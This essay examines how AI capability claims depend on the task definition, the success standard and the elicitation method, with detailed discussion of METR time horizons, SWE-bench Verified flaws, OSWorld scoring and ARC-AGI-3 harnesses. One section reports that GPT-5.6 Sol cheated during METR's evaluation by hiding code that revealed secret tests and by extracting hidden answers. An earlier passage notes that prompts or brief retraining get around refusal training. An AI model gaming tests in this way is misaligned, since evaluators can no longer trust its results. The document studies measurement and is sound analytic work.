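Harding and Sharadin start their own account with the task, which they call an operationalisation, because nobody can test whether a model is able to add without deciding what would count as adding. They write φ for the capability, c for the operationalisation and φ_c for the capability operationalised in that way. If someone tests Kevin's ability to spot forged Ming vases with vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence of that ability only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. The success condition can also cover more than answers. For addition, it could require the model to represent the two numbers internally or to carry out a certain computation.

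With c chosen, they state what they call the orthodox analysis, which they take to be the working assumption of most people in machine learning:

M is able to φ_c if and only if there are some background conditions in which M reliably φ_c's across the problems.

Background conditions include the prompt, the way of sampling answers and the software around the model, so they include most of what an evaluator does to elicit performance. In the earlier notation, the analysis requires that S(M, c, e) ≥ r for some e. The word "reliably" excludes UNIFORM, and "some" means that a model can have the capability even if it does badly in a poor test.

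Harding and Sharadin think this still counts too many things as capabilities, because a model can be reliably right by coincidence. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that the language model BERT relied largely on crude rules to do well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. GPT-4 did well on a set of questions about cause and effect that it had largely memorised.

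Their own proposal puts a condition inside the analysis:

M is able to φ_c if and only if there are background conditions in which, reliably across the problems, M succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at φ_c-ing.

They call being directed at a task "trying". They say a model was trying to add when "it was adding" predicts what the model would have produced from a different input, and does so better than rival explanations. The term doesn't imply that the model has a will or an intention.

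To find out whether an output was directed at adding, an evaluator can change the input in two ways. A change to the numbers matters to the sum, so the answer should change. A change of wording that leaves the numbers alone doesn't matter to the sum, so the answer should stay the same. Here are the two tests for 23 + 34, with three prompts that have each produced the correct answer, 57:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Answer when 23 becomes 24 | Answer when "+" becomes "plus" |
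| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 58 | 57 |
| An instruction to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 |
| An instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 |

Only the plain question produces the right pattern. If the system is told to output 57, its answer doesn't change with the numbers, and if it is told to pick at random, its answer can change when only the wording does. A truly random choice among the eleven whole numbers has a one-in-eleven chance of repeating 57, so a single rewording will sometimes fail to show that the choice is random. The chance that three rewordings all give 57 is one in 1,331.

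The two tests don't exclude everything they should. A model that multiplied the numbers would answer 782 to the original question and 816 when 23 became 24, and would still answer 782 when "+" became "plus". It would pass both tests and so count as trying to add and failing. An evaluator would need a third change, such as replacing "+" with "×", to see that the model was multiplying. Harding and Sharadin say in general terms that one has to look for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different answers, and they offer the two tests as only one way to apply their definition. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same behaviour. In translation, almost any change to the wording also changes the problem, so the second test can rarely be applied.

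The evaluator runs the problems under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't directed at the task, and looks for a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Suppose a model answers ten of 200 sums, all correctly, and replies to the other 190 with a joke. Its success rate is 5% overall but 100% on the sums it attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against putting much weight on results from such a narrow range of attempts, and ten sums are weak evidence because the model may have answered only the easy ones.

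### A model that never tries

Developers often train a finished model further on people's judgements of its answers, partly so that it will refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think that this training usually changes what the model tries to do but not what it can do. The training alters the parameters relatively little, a small amount of further training undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. A model that almost never writes hate speech after such training may therefore still be able to write it.

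But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would then say that the training had removed the ability. It might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, in which case the conditional analysis implies that it still has the ability. Keith Lehrer made the same objection to analyses of human ability in 1968. In his example, a man would succeed in taking a red sweet if he tried, but he can't take one because his horror of them makes him unable to try.

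The objection is worse if the "if" in the definition is the plain "if" of logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. UNIFORM never tries to do anything, so it would count as able to do everything. The definition therefore has to be about what would happen if the model tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this always has a definite answer for a model that never tries, given how little they mean by "trying".

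They reply by borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan. On the amended analysis, something is able to φ if some action is practically available to it and it would φ if it tried that action. For a language model, they suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce some text that would count as doing it. If the perfect training made all such texts vanishingly unlikely under every prompt, no suitable action would be available, and the model would no longer have the ability. The amended analysis also correctly implies that the man with the horror of red sweets is unable to take one, since reaching for one isn't available to him.

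This gives the intuitive verdict, but the probabilities depend on the prompt, so the analysis again needs a range of prompts, and a cut-off for how unlikely is too unlikely. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Harding and Sharadin's claims, that if very little further training gets a model to do something, this is indirect evidence that the model could already do it. Suppose no prompt can get a model to do a task, but an hour of retraining can. The amendment implies that the model lacked the ability before the retraining, while the retraining suggests that it already had it. People worried about theft of the model's parameters will care more about the retraining.

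### Capabilities as curves

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also start from what a system would do, but they have no condition about trying. They define capabilities as dispositions, and dispositions as stable, intrinsic features of a system. (They cite McKitrick's paper in support, although she argues that some dispositions are not intrinsic.) To measure a capability, an evaluator estimates

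p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For addition, v is giving the right answer, and π might include the number of digits, the number of steps and how much carrying the sum requires. The evaluator keeps the system the same, varies these features and records how the probability changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several features, and the capability is this whole pattern or something that the evaluator derives from it, such as the largest number of steps that the system handles reliably.

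They illustrate the problem with an average by imagining someone who measures the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. The person dips eight indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. Five of the eight respond, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. This number rises when the tea gets hotter, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

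Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which vary with how demanding the task is, from propensities, which vary with incentives, such as whether a request sounds justified or whether somebody seems to be watching. On this view, a model that has learnt to refuse has a low propensity to write hate speech but may still be capable of writing it. A system could even have a dangerous capability that no permissible test would elicit. Voudouris and colleagues propose estimating such capabilities from harmless tasks with a similar structure, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. That requires knowing which features the harmless and dangerous tasks share, and they admit that the field has no mature theory of this.

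It is less clear where the prompt belongs. At one point they allow π to include the time available, the tools and the ambiguity of the prompt. At another they treat sensitivity to prompt wording as a confound, which changes the score without reflecting the capability. If solved sums are part of π, K's scores of 98% with them and 60% without them are both points on K's surface. If solved sums are a confound, the evaluator has to decide which score is closer to K's real capability, and the formula doesn't determine that.

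Even if a disposition is intrinsic, it may not let us rank systems. Suppose P can add numbers of any length if there is nothing to carry, and Q can carry as often as necessary but can only add numbers of up to six digits. Each has a definite surface that belongs to it alone, but neither has the greater capability for addition until someone decides how much length matters compared with carrying. Voudouris and colleagues hold that dispositions come in degrees and can be compared. This is true along a single feature, and it is true of whole surfaces when one lies above the other everywhere.

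### "The test missed it"

One way to avoid all these difficulties is to define a capability by the test. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) takes capability to be what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He wants a quantity that researchers can observe without making assumptions about intelligence or the model's internal workings. The protocol specifies the problems, the prompts and the scoring, so nobody has to infer them from context or guess at a hidden disposition. Under this definition, K has a capability of 98% under the laboratory's protocol and 60% under the office's.

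Defining a capability as what a model does under a protocol makes it difficult to say that a test missed a capability, as evaluators often want to. Harding and Sharadin list ways of raising a model's scores without changing its parameters, including adding solved examples, asking it to reason in steps and changing how the software divides the input into pieces. When one of these changes raises a score, it is natural to say that the model could do better all along and the first test failed to show it. Under the protocol definition, however, the first test missed nothing, because it correctly measured one capability and the second test measured another.

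A defender of the protocol view can reply that "the test missed a capability" means only that some other reasonable protocol would have given a higher score. This is a good translation, and it explains why people look for better prompts. But it appeals to some protocol that nobody has stated yet, which makes it a version of the orthodox analysis. A narrower reply is to give up the phrase. If an evaluator reported that a model couldn't write working malware, and a customer got it to do so a month later, the defender would say that the report was still true of the protocol, though its readers would have good reason to complain.

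### A stronger rival

Suppose K's 98% on two-digit sums is the best score any model has achieved. Then another company releases L, which scores 99.5% on the same sums with the same prompt. Has K lost any capability, even though nobody has changed it?

K has lost first place. Lewis calls this a "Cambridge change", which can happen to anything, as when a number stops being the exchange rate between pounds and dollars. Voudouris and colleagues would add that K has lost no capability. They hold that dispositions are "properties of systems themselves, not artefacts of a comparison class", and that a measurement of one system must not depend on which others somebody tested. This is part of their objection to item response theory, a statistical method for scoring systems and problems together. On their view, "K is the best at sums" is a true or false comparison between capabilities, not a further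 capability of K.

The conditional analysis gives the same result if success is operationalised as giving correct sums, since K solves as many of them as before. But the definition also allows "scores higher than every model on the market" as the condition for success, in which case K would lose an ability on the day L is released. The protocol view is just as flexible. K's result is unchanged if the protocol uses a fixed list of sums, but falls from first to second if the protocol reports a rank.

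On Lewis's and Kratzer's accounts, "K can outscore every other model" becomes false, because K doesn't win in any situation where it gets at most 98% and L gets 99.5%. "K can add" stays true if the standard stays at 95%. But speakers who are used to L may start to expect 99%, and then "K can't really add" could be true when they say it, because the standard has changed even though K adds as well as before.

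Chess is a harder case. Suppose K won 60% of its games last week against the strongest program then available, but wins only 20% against L, which is now the strongest. K wins less often although it plays exactly as before. L had no part in K's attempts at sums, but it makes half the moves in a game of chess, so the rival has become part of the task. "Can beat the strongest program available" is therefore like the key's power to open the front door, and L is like a new lock. As with the key, someone who prefers intrinsic dispositions can name last week's opponent instead, and K will keep the ability to beat that opponent as long as copies of both programs exist.

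So a comparison class can affect a capability claim either by setting the standard or by supplying an opponent or audience. Only in the second case does it change what happens when the system makes an attempt. The four accounts treat the three items as follows:

| Account | Task | Elicitation method | Comparison class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis and Kratzer | Named by the verb, as in "speak Finnish" | Fixed if it is among the facts held fixed; otherwise bound by "some" | Not needed, though context may supply one |
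| Harding and Sharadin | Named by the operationalisation | Bound by "some", counting only outputs directed at the task | Not needed, though the success condition may include one |
| Voudouris and colleagues | Named, with its demands varied | Partly varied, partly controlled as a confound | Rejected |
| Hoscilowicz | Named by the protocol | Named by the protocol | Only if the protocol includes one |

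All four accounts need a task, and none needs a comparison class for every claim. They differ most over elicitation, and the office that types bare questions shows how much depends on it. For Harding and Sharadin, K has the general ability to add, because the laboratory's prompt brings it out. They also recognise a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability, for which the evaluator holds fixed whatever the users can't change. If the office's software sends K the bare question and the staff can't alter that, K lacks the narrower ability at the 95% standard. Harding and Sharadin compare such cases to a vase in bubble wrap, which is still breakable although nobody can break it while it's wrapped. The office manager needs the sums done, so she has more reason to ask about the deployment-specific ability.

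## Naming the task and the standard of success

The office manager who needs two-digit sums done can name her task exactly, because she could list every sum with its one right answer. Nobody could make such a list for programming, and competent programmers can disagree about whether a piece of work is finished. A speaker who names a task like programming has to decide how broadly to describe it, which problems represent it, what counts as solving one, and how often the system must succeed. In S(m, t, e) ≥ r, the first three decisions determine t and the last determines r.

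### How broadly to describe the task

A claim about a narrow task is easy to check but interests few people. "K can fix fault 18212 in the mathematics library SymPy" takes an afternoon to test, and only SymPy's users care about the result. More people care whether K can fix bugs, and still more whether it can program, but each of these claims covers many problems that nobody has tried K on. Harding and Sharadin use the term "operationalisation gap" for the difference between what a benchmark measures and what people care about in use, and they think every benchmark has one.

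How broadly a claim should describe the task depends on how someone will use the claim. Harding and Sharadin give the example of sorting film reviews into positive and negative. If a product will mostly handle reviews of romantic comedies, a test made up mostly of those reviews is better evidence about the product, but worse evidence about film reviews in general. A narrow task description doesn't guarantee that a good benchmark exists. Harding and Sharadin list organising one particular user's calendar, along with writing beautiful poetry, among the capabilities that resist benchmarks.

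Researchers often leave unclear what a benchmark is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, calls this the benchmark's phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and an answer counts if it exactly matches the correct one. The reviewers found a definition of the phenomenon in 78.2% of the benchmarks but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

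These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the proportions may differ for the tests that companies now quote.

A failure is hard to interpret when the phenomenon being measured is vague. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon was a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which might include recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right format. A model with a low overall score could be bad at either. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately.

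Evaluators must also decide where one task ends and the next begins. This matters to the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

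### Which problems stand for the task

The fairest way to choose problems is to draw them at random from a defined collection, but "programming" has no such collection. An evaluator can instead list the kinds of problem that matter and choose some of each. The easiest option is to use whatever problems are already available. In the review, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on this alone and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

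METR's results show how much the choice can matter. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each would take a skilled person, has the model attempt it several times, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs (not the task itself, as in S), p is the model's predicted success rate on tasks of that length, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

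In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks whose text is public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five tasks about optimising machine-learning code, a kind of work at which this model seems unusually good. Memorisation is another possible explanation, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

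### What counts as solving a problem

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real issue in a public Python project. The model gets a description of the issue and the project's code, then writes a change. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, decide whether the change is correct. Scoring this way takes little effort and applies the same standard to every model, but the tests may require something the description doesn't mention.

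OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. The tests required overly specific details of the code in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for things the description left out in 18.8%.

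In one problem, the model must fix a tool that ignores Python's type hints. The tests are too narrow because they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that fixes the tool but gives its function another name will fail. The tests for SymPy issue 18212 are too wide. The programmer who fixed that issue fixed two others in the same change, and the tests cover all three, although the description covers only one.

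So the tests set a different task from the one the benchmark describes. The model has to fix the described fault and also guess a name, or fix two further faults that are not in its instructions. Failing that task is weak evidence that a model can't fix faults, and passing it may be evidence of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed prior knowledge of which software version had introduced it.

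The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who fixed every fault as described but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might therefore score no more than 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for a better programmer to score higher.

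### Three ways to count cheating

A scoring rule can also be too lenient. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office and other computer work from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scorer checks only the points along the way, a driving route can earn credit.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited weaknesses of this sort so often that METR couldn't settle on a result (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested on the same harness.

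An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or throw it out. Suppose a model attempts a task six times: it succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and tries to cheat three times. The table shows its success rate on this invented task under each rule, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating attempts | Invented task | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
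| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 2 of 6 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 2 of 3 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 5 of 6 | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours come from the same attempts, so the model, tasks, prompts and harness were identical. Changing only the success criterion raised the estimate at least 24-fold. Discarding attempts in which the model cheated can also change the set of tasks, because a task has no data left if the model cheated on all six attempts. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way.

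METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This suits a claim about solving tasks within the rules, since someone who asks for a working program doesn't want one that passes the tests without working. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low.

The horizon is measured in the time people need to do the work honestly, and stealing the answer to a forty-hour task may take no longer than stealing the answer to a four-hour one. So although counting cheating as success might suit someone worried about what the model can break into, "over 270 hours" is not a sensible measure of the model's skill at either honest work or cheating.

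Harding and Sharadin's account favours excluding the attempts, because they weren't directed at the task. But the remaining attempts leave the estimate very uncertain. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so two of the estimates and much of the interval around the third fall outside the range it can measure reliably. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The choice of rule also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts a model with an 11.3-hour horizon roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6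 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas a 270-hour horizon would put it far ahead of both.

### Partial credit

SWE-bench Verified scores each task as all or nothing, but on longer tasks an agent can also earn partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email arrives halfway through that changes what it should claim. The scorer compares the final result with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

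*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, gives formulas for the two usual ways of combining the results. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

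Partial credit is better for tracking progress, because a binary score treats an agent that does nothing the same as one that forgets a final check. But the binary score is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over the work, because an expense claim with the wrong total is of little use to the employee, even if the agent passes the other 26 checkpoints.

In OSWorld 2.0's original results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best binary score, 20.6%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 72.6% on the same benchmark. That is a partial score, so it isn't comparable to the 20.6%, and the 3.5-fold difference between them doesn't measure improvement. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score, from the same runs as its 20.6%, was 54.8%.

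Even 54.8% and 72.6% are not quite comparable, because the first covers all 108 tasks in the June release and the second covers only the 82 tasks in the August release that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, which includes partial credit, is consistent with a binary score anywhere from zero to about 72%. The 70.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5 is a better comparison because it uses the same release and subset and also includes partial credit. The difference is 2.4 points, or the credit for about two tasks.

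The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. In the original results, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer of the tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

### How often the system must succeed

METR also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the fitted curve predicts success four times in five. In terms of the 50% horizon h, it is

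h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite, which METR has since enlarged. Both figures come from the same curve, so the model, the tasks and the rule for passing each task are the same. The gap between them is large because the curve is shallow, with an implied β of about 0.58. At that value, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only a third.

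METR had earlier estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, well below that of Claude Opus 4.5. At 80%, however, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly ahead, with 32 minutes. The two curves cross at a success rate of about 74%, so the models' ranking depends on the success rate required. The confidence intervals at 50% overlap widely, so neither order is certain.

The case for using a 50% success rate is mainly statistical. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that the result would depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe.

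Even the 50% horizon can fall when a model's results improve. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The success rate users need depends on how bad a failure would be. Users who can spot a bad answer can try again, but this helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

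A user who can't check the answers needs a much higher success rate. For harmful capabilities, the required rate may be very low. Harding and Sharadin note that a single success at producing hate speech may be cause for concern.

### "It can program"

People say that a model "can program" without making any of these decisions, and the claim is often useful and true. A novice can learn from it that the model is worth asking for help with a script. "GPT-5.6 Sol can program" also seems true whichever way METR counts cheating. This looks like a capability claim that needs no task.

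"GPT-5.6 Sol can program" names a task, although a vague one. Writing a function that sorts a list is clearly programming, translating a poem clearly isn't, and writing a spreadsheet formula is a borderline case. If someone said only "GPT-5.6 Sol can", with nothing in the conversation to complete the sentence, we wouldn't know what to test.

A vague claim can still be clearly true or false. One natural view is that it is true if it holds on every reasonable way of making it precise, and false if it holds on none. On this view, "GPT-5.6 Sol can program" is true, since even by METR's lowest estimate the model completes half of the software tasks that take a professional a full working day. The same claim is false of UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its text at random. If a model writes good short functions but damages any large project, "it can program" is neither clearly true nor clearly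 false until the speaker says which kind of programming she means.

Even if "can program" refers to a skill inside the model rather than a set of problems, we would have to know which problems the skill helps with to tell it apart from skill at law. We may not need a list to specify those problems, since some researchers describe a task by the demands it makes.

A broad claim needs evidence from more than one kind of test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for treating several benchmarks as measures of one capability. Their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that capability from others (discriminant validity). If scores on programming tests correlated as strongly with law exam scores as with each other, the programming tests might be measuring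 something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

These correlations can't show that any model is good at programming, because the scores could rise and fall together while all stayed low. The claim also needs high success rates on problems from across the range, including problems the model can't have seen in training. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which scores dropped significantly when models faced new questions similar to those in GSM8K. They also recommend examining the failures, some of which may be only a matter of format.

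Evidence for claims about jobs has to include work that automatic tests can't fully judge. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An employer deciding how many programmers to hire should give these results more weight than a few extra points on SWE-bench Verified.

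## Naming the elicitation method

Choosing a task and a standard of success fixes t and r in S(m, t, e) ≥ r, but leaves the elicitation method, e, unspecified. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark nonprofit ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports that one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same unpublished puzzles when only the elicitation method differed.

### What to record

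A model's name doesn't always identify the version. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its API, the interface for programmers, differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write privately before answering. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed a published cybersecurity score for Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher figure came from an effort level customers can't buy.

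A prompt can describe the kind of answer wanted as well as the problem. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message asking for clean code without unnecessary test files. The message resembled one in OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says it didn't optimise the message for the benchmark. But OpenAI mentions no such message for the rival models in its notes.

Tools can do part of a task for a model. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during its puzzle games, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. It leaves tools off by default, and it avoids web search in particular because a search could leak its unpublished puzzles.

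The harness, the software surrounding the model, also controls memory. A language model retains nothing between calls, so in a game of several hundred moves it can use only as much of its earlier reasoning as the harness sends back.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. The gap between the models is about 32 points for one attempt and 30 for four, but comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would give a gap of 43.

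Leaving attempts unreported can also mislead. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom take up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures. Announcements also often omit what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians helped.

The budget limits how long the model can work, and a model that can check its budget may pace itself. An evaluator who trains the model further should report how much and on what, because the training might teach it the skill being tested.

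None of these items matters every time, but it can take a test to find out whether one does. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent persistent memory, the ability to delegate work to other agents, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In tests on an earlier set of conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library had done better than a basic agent with few tools.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

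ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A system has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores more for finishing levels in fewer actions. ARC Prize's official scores come from games it calls semi-private, because it doesn't publish them but has to send them to AI companies' servers.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one action to the next, but it has to select what goes in them. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. The adapter also condenses earlier material when the conversation gets too long, which developers call compaction.

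ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Costs are to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
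| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. Raising reasoning effort from "low" to "max" added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter. So even the claim that Astra does much better when it reasons more depends on the harness.

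The 96.7% is puzzling if the adapter helps by preserving reasoning, because at "none" there should be little reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for more of the gain than one would guess, or the setting may not switch reasoning off completely. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the adapter always supplies both features. It is also strange that Astra did twice as well at "none" as at "low" on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so some of that difference may be luck.

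Astra's best score with the adapter also cost less than its best score without it. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) with the adapter. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve runs in the table cost more, so a report should give the amount spent as well as the cap.

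OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory might matter so much in these games. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

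Those two scores are OpenAI's own, and neither is comparable with Sol's official 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize considers the semi-private games easier than the public ones, but Sol scored lower on them, so it isn't safe to convert one kind of score into the other.

When OpenAI launched Astra, its results table listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. The figures for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness. TNW repeated the Astra and Sol figures in its launch coverage, and later pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

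The 92-point gap in OpenAI's table shrinks to 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from running Astra with the adapter instead. The adapter would presumably help Sol too. If it added 25 points to Sol's score, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, Astra would lead by 67 points when both models used the adapter. Astra is far ahead on either harness, but no single figure describes the size of its lead.

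The effort levels should match as well. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort level, but ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high", according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored 54.8% at "high" on the Standard harness. Even that comparison is approximate, because the two companies may not mean the same amount of reasoning by "high".

### The same conditions or the best conditions

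ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what makes a comparison fair. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, in reply to OpenAI's July results, said it standardises its tests and leaves out provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. OpenAI answers that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in conditions that they weren't trained for and that most customers won't use.

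Another reason ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard is that it wants to measure the model's intelligence, and a score from a harness built for a particular game partly reflects the intelligence of whoever built the harness. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

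That is a good reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction. Those features contain nothing about any game, and any developer can switch them on. They also seem to have helped Astra on games that ARC Prize has never published. ARC Prize could still say that a sufficiently general system should manage with its own notes, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. Testing whether a system can do that is reasonable, but it answers a narrower question than how well Astra can play.

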